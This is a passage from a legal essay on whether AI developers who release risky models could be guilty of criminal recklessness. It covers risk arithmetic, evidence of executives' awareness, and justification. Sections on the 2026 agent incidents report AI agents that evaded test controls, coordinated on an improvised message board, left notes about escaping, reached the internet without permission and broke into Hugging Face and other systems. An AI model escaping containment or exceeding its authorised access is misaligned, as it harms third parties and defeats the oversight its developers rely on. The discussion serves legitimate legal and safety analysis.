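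Colorado's judges made gravity part of the test for "substantial", and other authorities take a similar approach. *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness* (Robinson, 2003) describes a sliding scale on which a less likely harm must be more serious before the criminal law prohibits the risk. A guide to Australia's federal criminal code from the Australian Attorney-General's Department records an even broader view, that anything more than a "bare logical possibility" is enough when the conduct has no redeeming social value, though other Australian writers are more cautious. Simons suggests dropping the word "substantial" and letting the jury decide whether the risk was unjustifiable.

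Neither the Hall nor the Malone opinion decides whether gravity includes the number of people at risk. The Colorado court compared death with minor harm, not one death with a billion. A defence lawyer could argue that the manslaughter statute already fixes the harm as the death of another person, so the jury has nothing else to weigh. The prosecution would answer that "nature and degree" naturally covers a danger to a whole city. That seems the better reading, because a person who takes a small chance of poisoning a reservoir surely takes a graver risk than one who takes the same chance with a glass of water.

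### One release out of fifty

Most public estimates of catastrophe concern the whole industry. A court trying one company would need to know the attributable risk, the part of the overall risk that the company's particular act adds.

Suppose that the industry has a 20% chance of causing human extinction, and that the chance is spread evenly over 50 major model releases. If each release carries the same risk *p*, the chance of getting through all 50 safely is (1 − *p*)^50, which must equal 0.8. The risk per release is therefore:

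*p* = 1 − (0.8)^(1/50) ≈ 0.00445, or about 0.45%

That is roughly one chance in 225, far less than the revolver's one in six. But about 8 billion people are alive, and 0.445% of 8 billion is about 36 million. This is the expected number of deaths, which is the probability of the disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill. It is an average over possible outcomes, and in nearly all of them nobody dies.

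The answer changes a great deal if only a few releases are dangerous or if the starting estimate is lower. Each cell below gives the risk from one dangerous release, then the expected deaths.

| Industry-wide risk | Spread over 50 releases | All in 5 releases | All in 1 release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.45%; 36 million | 4.4%; 350 million | 20%; 1.6 billion |
| 1% | 0.02%; 1.6 million | 0.2%; 16 million | 1%; 80 million |
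| 0.01% | 0.0002%; 16,000 | 0.002%; 160,000 | 0.01%; 800,000 |

If "substantial" means a probability of at least 5%, only one of these nine cases would qualify, the one in which a single release carries the entire 20%. If it depends on expected deaths, even the smallest figure in the table is about 96,000 times that of the revolver, which carries one-sixth of an expected death. The choice between these two readings therefore matters more than the choice of estimate.

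The risk is probably not spread evenly across releases, because a weak model cannot do what a much more capable one might. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, as quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, found that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control. If that is right, most of the risk lies in later releases. A developer could use this to defend a model already on sale, but it would worsen the legal position of whoever releases a model that can cause such a loss of control.

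The figures also depend on what "catastrophe" means. If half of the 20% covered outcomes in which people lost power over their future but nobody died, the chance of extinction would be 10%. The risk per release would then fall to about 0.21%, and the expected deaths to about 17 million. The risk also depends on whether a company's releases are counted together. Using the original 20%, a company responsible for ten of the 50 releases would have created a combined risk of about 4.4%, nearly ten times the figure for one. A prosecutor might cite Malone's three trigger pulls as a reason to add the releases together, but Malone made all three in one sitting with the gun against the same boy, while a company decides on each release separately, often months apart and with new test results.

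The calculation also leaves out the claim that a rival would have created the same risk anyway, which goes to justification.

### The objection from tiny risks

If a grave enough harm can make up for any probability, however low, the law of recklessness might cover almost everyone who works with a new technology. With 8 billion people alive, a one in 48 billion chance of human extinction carries the same expected deaths as firing a revolver at someone once with one bullet in its six chambers. No laboratory could show that its next virus experiment was safer than that, and the makers of a new search engine probably couldn't either.

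Simons discusses a version of this problem in *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?*, his review of a 2009 book by Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan, written with Stephen Morse. They propose dropping the minimum level of risk and asking only whether a person's reasons outweighed the risks he thought he was taking. Simons notes that an unfriendly critic could object that this makes a criminal of a man who walks through a crowd hoping that someone will bump into him and get hurt.

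One reply is that the requirements of unjustifiability and gross deviation would exclude most of these cases. Simons argues that when a risk is very small, either consent or a small social benefit can justify it. His example is a murderer driving carefully to her victim's house. Her drive puts other road users at very slight risk for a wicked purpose, but if she also drops a friend at a shop on the way, that probably justifies the risk to them. Other drivers accept small risks from careful motorists because they impose the same risks themselves. This argument from consent is weaker for extinction, because the people at risk include billions who have had no say in AI development and do not impose a similar risk on anyone.

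Another reply is that expected deaths are a poor measure of how people should think about risk. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) compares several bets with the same expected value. One is a coin toss that wins ten or loses one, and another is a lottery that pays millions but has a one-in-a-million chance of winning. Nearly everyone would treat these bets differently, and some theorists think it reasonable to ignore very unlikely outcomes. A juror could likewise refuse to let an enormous number of possible deaths decide the case when their probability is almost nil. But it is hard to say how low the probability must be. A juror might reasonably ignore one chance in 500,000, the smallest in the table, but one in 225 is harder to dismiss, since few people would board an aircraft with those odds of crashing.

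The objection is also weaker if the prosecution must show some evidence for the risk, such as a known mechanism, a worrying test result or a previous near miss. Even the broad Australian formula excludes bare logical possibilities. A court that required such evidence would exclude the search engine without choosing a percentage, but would not necessarily exclude an AI model that had already helped a tester plan the release of a pathogen.

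### Whether the danger must be real

Suppose the mechanic in the earlier example mixed up two job sheets and the driver's brakes are in perfect order. The driver believes there is a one in five chance that they will fail, and drives down the hill anyway. Her attitude is as bad as before, but the van is safe. An AI executive who puts the chance of extinction at 20% might be in the same position, since the estimate shows what the executive believed but not that the technology is dangerous.

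American courts generally require the danger to be real. *Knowledge, Risk, and Wrongdoing* (Johnson, 2011) collects cases in which judges describe the size of a risk as objective, separate from the defendant's state of mind. In one, a Texas mother had left her two children with a boyfriend whose house had no utilities and who used candles for light. Both children died in a fire. The state's highest criminal court said it would measure the probability and magnitude of the harm objectively, and ordered her acquittal. In another, California's supreme court treated a "high probability of causing death" as the objective part of a murder charge against a woman whose two dogs had killed a neighbour.

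Many theorists find this puzzling. For someone who knew every fact at the moment of the act, the probability of harm would be either one or zero. In Malone's case, anyone who knew which chamber held the cartridge and how the cylinder turned would have known that the third pull would fire the gun. Malone testified that he had loaded the chamber just to the right of the firing position and did not expect the gun to go off. The court's figure of 60% makes sense only for someone who knows that one of the five chambers is loaded but not which pull will reach it.

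Johnson's solution relies on the phrase "circumstances known to him" in the *Model Penal Code*'s definition. He argues that a jury should calculate the risk from the facts the defendant knew, leaving out facts he did not know and any false beliefs he held. The phrase goes back to Oliver Wendell Holmes, who used the idea in an 1884 Massachusetts case about a doctor whose patient died after he kept her in kerosene-soaked flannels for three days. The doctor's expectation that she would recover did not reduce the risk for legal purposes, because the test was how dangerous the treatment was in the circumstances he knew about.

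The same rule should apply to mistaken pessimism. If an executive's 20% rests on a misunderstanding of how AI works, that does not make a safe model dangerous, but the facts behind the estimate still count. The driver with the mixed-up job sheets does not know that her brakes are bad, but she knows that a mechanic told her so, and mechanics are usually right. A developer may similarly know that a model deceived its testers, or that earlier agents broke out of a test environment. A jury could assess the risk from those facts even if the model later turned out to be harmless. On this approach, a safety report is better evidence of the size of the risk than a chief executive's percentage.

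Alexander, Ferzan and Morse take the opposite view, that culpability depends only on what the person believed. On their view, an executive who believed in a 20% risk and released the model without good enough reasons would be culpable even if the model could never have hurt anyone. Robinson finds a similar tendency in the *Model Penal Code*, which grades offences without regard to whether the defendant actually created a prohibited risk. He thinks most state legislatures would want a lighter grade when there was no such risk, although they copied the code's wording without noticing the conflict.

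Later drafters have sometimes been clearer about whether the risk must exist. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Report No. 2* (2017), a draft for the District's criminal code, defines a reckless person as one who is "aware of a substantial risk". When defining knowledge, the commission explained that awareness implies a true belief, and it used "believes" where a mistaken belief would be enough. If "aware" means the same in the definition of recklessness, a person cannot be aware of a risk that does not exist.

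A real danger is not enough by itself either. In *People v. Strong*, which Simons discusses, a man put three knives and a hatchet into a follower's chest, believing he had the power to prevent any harm. New York's highest court held that the jury should have had the option of convicting him of negligent homicide, since he might not have perceived the risk. Courts elsewhere have been less lenient towards confident defendants. In most states, it is sensible to assume that a prosecutor must prove both a real risk and the defendant's awareness of it, and a developer's public estimate of the risk is mainly evidence of awareness.

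Whether the danger was real is likely to matter most if prosecutors bring charges before any disaster. After a disaster, few jurors would doubt that the danger had been real, although they would have to avoid treating the outcome as proof that the risk had been obvious. If no one has been harmed, the prosecution may also have to show who was in danger. The Colorado Supreme Court (2018) ruled against prosecutors who had charged a drunk driver, Isidore Griego, with attempted reckless manslaughter over two incidents in which he had not put any particular person at risk. A risk of extinction would avoid that problem because it endangers everyone, but some endangerment offences also require the danger to be imminent.

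### Proving an unprecedented risk

In Hall's case, the prosecution relied on people who had seen him ski, a coroner who could judge the force of the impact, and a detective who knew how often such collisions had killed. AI has never caused human extinction, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate. A prosecutor would need experts to explain how the disaster might happen and why the company's conduct made it more likely.

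In federal courts and many states, the judge must first decide whether an expert's method is reliable enough for the jury to hear the testimony. The leading case is *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Johnson quotes the Supreme Court's statement in that case that knowledge means more than "subjective belief or unsupported speculation". A judge may consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has a known error rate, and whether other specialists accept it. A bare p(doom) seems unlikely to meet these criteria, because nobody can test a forecast of human extinction by repeating the events, and forecasters have no record of earlier human extinctions to check their forecasts against.

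Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who has put the probability of AI doom at 10% to 20%, told CNN that people who make such estimates are giving "their gut feeling". Axios concludes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. The highest estimate it reports is 99.99%, from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. It also reports that Amodei puts the odds at 10% to 25%, and that Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some people who give a figure mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control.

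A more structured estimate would be easier to cross-examine. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, divide the question into four ways in which humanity might survive:

- scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful;
- humanity bans the research;
- powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity;
- people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

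Catastrophe requires all four to fail, so its probability is the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that each later one fails given that the earlier ones have.

Reasonable people using this method can also reach very different totals. A witness who gives each safeguard a 60% chance of failing will get about 13%, which is about 1,300 times the 0.01% reached by a witness who gives each a 10% chance. Lawyers could at least ask both witnesses what evidence they had for each step. But Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years, and their "existential risk" covers near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy as well as extinction, so a jury considering one model release could not simply adopt the result.

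When experts disagree this much, the jury decides whom to believe rather than averaging their estimates, and the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the risk was substantial. If the jurors think 0.01% might well be the right figure, they should convict only if they consider a 0.01% risk substantial too. The prosecutor would then have to argue that even the lowest credible estimate is enough because so many lives are at stake, and that argument is open to the objection about tiny risks.

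The prosecution has a better argument, based on disagreement among experts. Suppose four equally good mechanics inspect the van. Three say the brakes are sound, and the fourth says there is a one in five chance that they will fail on the hill. The driver cannot adopt the majority's answer and treat the risk as zero. If she has no reason to trust one mechanic more than another, her overall risk is about 5%. Experts disagree about AI in much the same way, and their disagreement is one of the circumstances known to a developer. But the mechanics' confidence rests on having examined the same brakes and seen others like them fail, and no AI forecaster has comparable experience.

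A prosecutor would therefore do better with a narrower danger. Experts can test whether a model gives useful instructions for making a pathogen, compare the results with those of people who have no access to the model, and explain how many deaths an outbreak might cause. They would still disagree about whether anyone would use the instructions, but they would be assessing the same model and the same event, and the prosecution would not need to estimate the probability of human extinction.

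## Conscious disregard: what a published estimate proves

A prosecutor who proves that an AI model was dangerous must still prove that the defendant knew it. A chief executive's published estimate of catastrophe looks like a confession on this point. To get from the estimate to conscious disregard, however, a jury would have to accept five things:

1. The executive said that AI carried a serious risk of mass death.
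2. The executive meant it.
3. The risk included the one created by the act in the charge.
4. The executive still believed this at the time of the act.
5. The executive went ahead anyway.

It is usually easy to prove what the executive said, though the rest of the argument is harder to prove. Most of these statements are on video or in signed posts. A press office or law firm may have drafted some, but an executive who signs a document generally adopts what it says.

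### Whether the executive meant it

Some critics think the warnings are marketing. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives talk up distant dangers to make current problems such as discrimination and deepfakes look small, and to suggest that only they can control the technology. He points out that several executives, including Musk, called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, but none of them kept to it.

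If a jury agreed with Kayser-Bril, it might have to acquit, because someone who repeats a warning he thinks is false is not aware of the risk. A prosecutor would argue that the executive meant the warning and consciously disregarded the risk by carrying on. Both explanations fit the same conduct, so lawyers would look for evidence of what the executive said in private.

Such evidence can reach a jury. According to press reports cited by the Florida Attorney General, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had to read from his personal diary in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against the company. The entries quoted in the complaint are about money, but a diary could also record fears about a model. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general told the company to preserve its internal records of the July 2026 break-in at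 Hugging Face, including notes an AI agent had left itself about escaping its controls.

There is also some public evidence of sincerity. Altman wrote about extinction in February 2015, before he had an AI company to promote. The heads of several larger technology companies have played down the risk, which suggests that frightening people is not an obvious way to sell AI. But neither point shows that an executive believed a particular percentage.

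An executive might also exaggerate a risk he believes in, saying 10% in interviews and 1% to colleagues. The jury would then have to decide whether believing in a 1% risk counts as being aware of a substantial one. Insincerity is an unattractive defense in any case, because the executive would have to tell jurors that he had misled the public and perhaps Congress.

### Which risk, and when

An executive can believe that AI has a 25% chance of ending badly and still believe that her own company's latest model is harmless, just as a driver can think vans are dangerous without thinking that her own van has bad brakes. The executive may even have founded the company because she thought its rivals were careless. A prosecutor would ask why she thought her own model was different, and the answer would probably depend on its test results.

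At the TED conference in April 2025, Altman said OpenAI learned to build safe systems by releasing them "while the stakes are relatively low". The Florida Attorney General quotes this as evidence of carelessness. A defence lawyer could use it to show that Altman thought the danger lay in later models. The quotation would help the defence less if the charge concerned the death of one user, because a system that poses little risk to humanity may still endanger that user.

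The table compares four kinds of evidence, assuming that the executive saw each one before acting.

| Evidence | What it would show the executive knew | What the prosecutor would still have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| A forecast about AI in general | Some AI system might cause a catastrophe | The executive connected that danger with this model |
| A warning about a future type of system | Systems of that type might be dangerous | The executive thought this model belonged to that type |
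| A test result for one model | This model could do a particular dangerous thing | The executive knew that people might misuse it or that safeguards might fail |
| A report of an earlier escape | Controls on this model or a similar one had failed | The executive knew that another failure could kill someone |

The executive must have been aware of the risk when committing the act, so the date of an estimate matters. A developer's view of a model can change quickly as test results come in. An estimate from 2023 is therefore weak evidence of what an executive believed about a 2026 release, unless the executive kept repeating it. A memo approving the release would be much better evidence, especially if it described the remaining danger.

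Optimism at the time would not necessarily help the defence. In September 2024, Altman predicted that AI would bring "astounding triumphs", including fixing the climate. Someone can expect such benefits and still think there is a serious chance of disaster, just as a driver can expect to arrive safely while knowing that her brakes may fail.

### The 2026 agent incidents as notice

The Hugging Face break-in is a good example of specific notice because the same testing programme had shown earlier signs of trouble. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes cybersecurity tests in which models with reduced safeguards got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. In late May, an internal team noticed that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an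 alert, but on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

In early July, heavy agent activity disabled an internal service. Security staff repaired it and OpenAI restarted the tests. Within days, agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI did not connect its models with the break-in until 20 July.

These signs are better evidence of awareness than any forecast, but it is hard to prove who understood them. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or realise how significant the agents' communication was. If so, they knew about a security problem but may not have known that agents could escape and attack another company. Whether a court can combine what different employees knew is a separate question about corporate liability.

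Senator Hawley's criticism of OpenAI included both kinds of evidence. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, reports that Hawley called it reckless to continue testing after detecting the behaviour, and gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions. Hawley also cited recent warnings about existential risk, according to Kapko. The complaint about continued testing is much closer to the criminal definition, because it concerns a decision made after a warning sign. A prosecutor would have to show that whoever made the decision knew about the sign.

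OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. This is closer to admitting negligence than recklessness, since it suggests that staff missed the importance of what they saw.

It would be harder to plead ignorance about later tests. In August, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and acknowledged that capable agents without proper safeguards could take dangerous actions that no human had directed. Anyone who approved that text would struggle to claim afterwards that they had never considered an escape. More incidents followed, and Platkin LLP cites reports that developers were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of autonomous cyberattacks and similar events. One involved unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database.

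Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models reached the internet because of a misconfiguration in another company's test environment. Anthropic says it began reviewing transcripts on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day, after finding signs that Claude might have been online. If nobody at Anthropic knew about the misconfiguration, nobody there consciously disregarded the risk it created. Stopping the tests is also good evidence that staff took the risk seriously once they found it.

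The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a different sort of incident. Its testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model used it to take a series of unauthorised actions. The testers knew about the connection, so the question would be whether they realised that the model might misuse it.

None of these accounts describes a death, and knowing that an agent might break into a software platform is not enough for a manslaughter charge. *The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that American law mainly tries to stop people from repeating roughly the same behaviour that has killed before. On that view, a case about an agent that disabled a hospital would depend heavily on whether jurors thought this was roughly the same as breaking into Hugging Face. A test showing that the model could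 disable hospital equipment would make the connection much easier to prove.

### Going ahead with precautions

In everyday speech, to disregard a risk is to ignore it, and an executive who spends heavily on safety has not ignored the risk. The legal meaning is less clear. In the High Court of Australia's *Banditt v The Queen* (2005), a man appealed against a conviction that rested on sexual assault. He argued that being aware the woman might not consent was not enough to make him reckless, and that the jury also had to find he would have continued even if he had known she did not consent. The court dismissed his appeal. If an American court took the same approach to the *Model Penal Code*, a prosecutor would not have to show that an executive was callous, and an executive who worried about the risk but released the model anyway could still have disregarded it.

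The English case *Chief Constable of Avon and Somerset v Shimmen* (1986) deals more directly with precautions. Shimmen, a martial artist, was showing his friends how well he could control a kick. He aimed to stop just short of a shop window but broke it. He said he had considered the risk and thought he had removed as much of it as possible by leaving a two-inch gap. The court held that he was reckless because he had seen that some risk remained and kicked anyway.

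The US Supreme Court took a more generous view of precautions in *Farmer v. Brennan*, the prison case that distinguished civil from criminal recklessness. It adopted the subjective test from criminal law, but said that officials who knew of a serious danger to prisoners could avoid liability if they responded reasonably, even if they failed to prevent the harm. An AI executive would rely on this passage, although it comes from a civil case about the duties of prison staff.

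*Farmer* and *Shimmen* are easier to reconcile if the jury looks at the risk the defendant believed remained after the precautions. Suppose an executive believes that a model without safeguards has a 4% chance of helping someone cause a deadly outbreak. If she believes the safeguards will remove nine-tenths of that risk, she is aware of a 0.4% chance. If her testers have told her that the safeguards will remove only half of it, and she believes them, she is aware of a 2% chance. The jury would then decide whether the remaining risk was substantial and whether she had a good enough reason to take it.

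Precautions can therefore help both the defense and the prosecution, because they reduce the risk but also show that the executive knew about it. An executive who adopts safeguards against biological weapons cannot easily claim that she never considered the possibility of a biological attack.

### Executives who think the risk is negligible

An executive who sincerely thinks the danger is negligible is not reckless, even if the belief is foolish. In *R v G*, the leading English authority, two boys aged 11 and 12 lit newspapers behind a shop, threw them under a plastic dustbin and left. The fire spread and caused about £1 million of damage, according to the Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution*, a page of case reports. Everyone at the trial accepted that neither boy had realised the fire might spread.

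The trial judge had to follow an earlier ruling, *R v Caldwell*, so he told the jury to ask whether the risk would have been obvious to a reasonable person, without allowing for the boys' age. The jury convicted them. The House of Lords overturned the convictions in 2003. It accepted that people who fail to notice an obvious risk may be accused of "stupidity or lack of imagination", but held that this should not make them guilty of a serious crime.

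An executive who has read the arguments about extinction and honestly finds them silly would not be consciously disregarding the risk, but might still be criminally negligent. If one executive thinks a model has a 10% chance of causing mass death and another thinks it has none, and both release it, only the first is consciously running the risk.

Jurors do not have to believe a defendant who claims not to have noticed a risk. According to the High Court of Australia, Lord Bingham said in *R v G* that jurors could infer awareness of the risk from the circumstances, including what the defendant had said at the time.

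The Australian judges also quoted Lord Edmund-Davies, who dissented in *Caldwell*. He thought a jury could not convict a defendant of recklessness just because he said a risk had never crossed his mind. But a defendant who admitted closing his mind to the risk would probably lose, because nobody can do that without first realising that the risk exists.

Not believing that AI could cause extinction is no defence to a charge of recklessness about a more ordinary risk. An executive may dismiss talk of superintelligence and still know from a report that the company's model gives useful advice to people who want to make a pathogen.

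### Wilful blindness

A cautious executive might avoid learning inconvenient facts. The law calls this wilful blindness and may treat it as knowledge. The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a civil dispute about a deep fryer patent. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, had copied a fryer made by the French company SEB. It then asked a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents, but didn't mention the copying.

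The Supreme Court borrowed its test for wilful blindness from criminal law. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. This is more than recklessness requires. The court held that a known risk of infringement was not enough to make Pentalpha liable, but found that the company had been wilfully blind.

The driver would be wilfully blind if she heard her brakes grinding, felt almost sure they were about to fail, and told the mechanic not to phone her with the results of his inspection. An executive could do much the same by cancelling a test because he was almost certain it would show that a model could help build a biological weapon.

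A general estimate would rarely be enough. An executive who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% does not believe it is highly probable. Testing too little is also different from deliberately avoiding the answer, because a company can cut a test short when it is in a hurry, without caring much what the test would have shown. Florida's own explanation for the shortened testing of GPT-4o, for example, is that OpenAI wanted to launch before Google.

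Prosecutors do not usually need this doctrine to prove recklessness, because someone who believes that a danger is highly probable is already aware of a substantial risk. The doctrine is more useful for offences that require knowledge, such as a hypothetical offence of knowingly releasing a model with a particular dangerous capability.

### Hearsay and employees' posts

The executive's statement must also be admissible. Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers as proof that it is true. Courts generally exclude it, partly because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made it. There is an exception for a party's own statements when the other side offers them, because defendants cannot reasonably object that they had no chance to cross-examine themselves. The Federal Rules of Evidence reach the same result by classifying such statements as not hearsay.

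A judge might exclude an expert's 20% estimate of catastrophe as unreliable but admit an executive's own 20% estimate under the exception, which does not require the speaker to have expert knowledge or a sound method. The judge could tell the jury to treat the number as evidence of what the executive believed, not of how dangerous AI is.

Executives cannot use the same exception to bring in their own reassuring statements. But when the prosecution quotes only part of a statement, Federal Rule 106 lets the defence have the rest admitted if, in fairness, the jury should consider it too. The jury would therefore probably hear both parts of Amodei's estimate, a 25% chance of a very bad outcome and a 75% chance of a good one.

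A warning sent to an executive is admissible for another reason. If a safety team emails its chief executive a worrying test result, the prosecution can use the email to show that she received the warning. The email is not hearsay when used for that purpose, because it shows notice whether or not the result was correct.

Under the federal rules of evidence, a prosecutor can use an employee's statement against the employer if it concerned a matter within the scope of the job and the employee still worked there when they made it. Hubinger's job at Anthropic is alignment research, so a court would probably admit his comment about the missing plan in a case against the company. It would be less likely to admit a similar post by someone in the accounts department. Posting from a personal account would not necessarily keep a statement out of evidence.

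The requirement of current employment could exclude some of the most striking posts. Leike published his complaint about OpenAI's safety culture after his last day there. Lawyers might dispute whether Coxon still worked for Anthropic when he announced his resignation. A prosecutor could avoid the problem by calling either man as a witness, which would also let the defence question him.

California, where several of the largest developers have their headquarters, has a narrower rule for cases in its own courts. The employee generally needs authority to speak for the company on the subject, which usually means someone senior. In any court, a post that is admissible against a company is not automatically admissible against its chief executive, because the employee works for the company rather than for the executive. That might change if the executive replied that she agreed, since a court could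 then treat the post as her own statement.

### Unfair prejudice

Federal Rule of Evidence 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value as proof. Evidence is unfairly prejudicial if it might lead jurors to convict for the wrong reason, such as fear or dislike of the defendant, not just because it damages the defence.

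A judge might well exclude Musk's phrase "summoning the demon" because it is frightening but too vague to prove much. Evidence of Altman's guns and gas masks also seems more likely to turn a jury against him than to show what he knew about a product. A judge would be much less willing to exclude a test report that an executive had read before approving a release, however alarming its contents.

It is harder to predict whether a court would admit the May 2023 joint statement on extinction. The statement would be useful evidence if a defendant who signed it denied ever considering human extinction. But if the defendant admitted thinking about it, the statement would add little, and a judge might worry that jurors would dwell on the end of the world throughout the trial.

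### The First Amendment

Executives have a constitutional right to say that AI might kill everyone, but prosecutors can still use the statement as evidence. The leading case is *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993). Todd Mitchell, who was Black, had been talking with friends about a scene in the film *Mississippi Burning* in which a white man beats a Black boy. He asked them whether they felt "hyped up to move on some white people", then pointed out a white boy walking past. The group beat the boy so badly that he spent four days in a coma.

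A jury convicted Mitchell of aggravated battery and found that he had chosen his victim because of the victim's race. That finding raised the maximum sentence from two years to seven, and the judge gave him four. Mitchell argued that Wisconsin was punishing him for his opinions. The US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that the First Amendment allows prosecutors to use a defendant's speech to prove motive or intent, or to establish the elements of a crime. The court also rejected as too speculative the concern that people would keep their prejudices to themselves for fear that a prosecutor might later quote them.

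The same reasoning would apply to conscious disregard, because it is an element of recklessness. The crime would be the dangerous act, such as releasing a model, and the executive's warning would help prove what she knew when she did it. A law against publishing a high estimate of the risk of catastrophe would be different, because it would punish the speech itself.

The speech must still be relevant. In *Dawson v. Delaware* (1992), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors in a murder case should not have told the sentencing jury that the defendant belonged to a white racist prison gang, because his membership had nothing to do with the crime. A prosecutor could therefore quote an executive's estimate of a model's danger, but could not bring up her political opinions merely to make the jury dislike her.

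## Unjustifiable risk: benefits, precautions and the claim that others would build it anyway

An executive who releases a model knowing that it might kill people is not reckless if she has a good enough reason. The official commentary to the *Model Penal Code* gives the example of a surgeon who knows that his operation is very likely to be fatal but reasonably believes that the patient has no safer chance. The surgeon commits no crime, even though the patient may be far more likely to die than if someone had pointed a revolver with one loaded chamber at him and pulled the trigger.

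The surgeon's case is easy because the patient would otherwise die, no safer treatment exists, and the patient bears the risk but also stands to gain from it. Most people would judge a surgeon differently if he chose the dangerous operation because it was quicker, or operated on a healthy person to learn something that might help others. A jury in an AI case would have to decide which of these surgeons the developer most resembled.

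### What the jury weighs

The code has no formula for justification and leaves the weighing to the jury.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Häggström compares Sam Altman, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5, with a taxi driver who offers to jump the gap in a lifting bridge. The jump would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, and Häggström thinks any sane passenger would refuse. A new model may do far more good than saving five minutes, but it also puts far more people at risk, and in both cases the worst outcome is much worse than the best outcome is good.

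A developer would answer that powerful AI might cure diseases or prevent other disasters. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström discusses, uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept in exchange for developing AI. Aaronson's own figure is 2%, partly because he hopes AI will protect humanity from other threats. Häggström gives no figure of his own, but he warns against accepting a 2% risk for each new model. After 35 releases at that rate, humanity would more likely than not be extinct.

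Benefits count for less if people could have them slightly later at lower risk. The driver of the van with bad brakes can make her delivery by either route, so taking the steep hill saves her only ten minutes. If a developer could release the same medical model after another month of testing, skipping the tests saves only a month, though that month might matter a great deal to a dying patient.

Civil courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) concerned a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner who leaves out a precaution is negligent if

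*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the accident and *L* the loss it would cause. If the precaution would only reduce the risk, *P* should be the size of the reduction. Suppose a week of extra testing would cut the chance of an outbreak that kills 1,000 people from 2% to 1%. The testing would save ten lives on average, and the jury would compare them with a week's delay. No criminal court has to use this formula, but a prosecutor could borrow the reasoning to argue that a particular shortcut was unjustified even if AI development as a whole is worthwhile.

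Jurors assess the benefits of a risk, like its dangers, on the facts the defendant knew. If the van driver takes the hill to save time, and finds at the bottom that a stowaway in the back urgently needed a hospital, her purpose was still to save time. But jurors decide for themselves how much that purpose is worth. A few AI researchers have suggested that it might not be so bad if machines replaced humanity, but a developer who sincerely believed this could not expect a jury to count human extinction as a benefit.

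Patients usually agree to surgery, but nobody has asked the world's population about AI. Häggström concludes that the medical rule of informed consent fits AI development badly. If every person had a veto, no large engineering project could go ahead, and consent without a veto would not really be informed consent. He argues that developers should instead have the collective consent of a well-informed public, given through elections in which AI risk is a central issue. In 2025 he wrote that nothing like this had happened.

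Criminal law does not require democratic consent, but without it a developer cannot argue, as a surgeon can, that the people at risk chose to accept the risk. A defence lawyer might reply that elected governments have heard the warnings and allowed the work to continue. That is some evidence that the work is acceptable, though legislators often leave an activity legal because they have not agreed what to do about it.

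### Gross deviation, industry practice and safety frameworks

A jury might think a release was a mistake on balance and still acquit, because a mistake is not necessarily a gross deviation. An executive who weighed the evidence seriously and got a close question wrong would have a good defence on this point.

AI companies could also argue that their competitors run similar risks and take similar precautions. In civil cases, courts treat industry practice as relevant but not decisive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm after missing weather warnings because they had no working radios. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but the court held these owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. A prosecutor could make the same argument about AI. Jurors may still hesitate to call a practice a gross deviation if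 every major competitor follows it.

The result may depend on the industry chosen for comparison. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nobody should build superintelligence, compare AI companies with bridge engineers. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the book's website, they write that engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over 50 years. They contrast this with Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% for a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation, which is at least 10,000 times higher. If a bridge had that chance of killing even one person, they argue, engineers would consider building it closer to homicide than to normal practice.

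The comparison is a little unfair to Amodei, because his estimate covers AI in general while the engineers' standard applies to one bridge, and engineers have thousands of earlier bridges to learn from. But the gap is so large that a developer would probably have to explain why such different standards are reasonable, and the newness of the field is not a very reassuring explanation.

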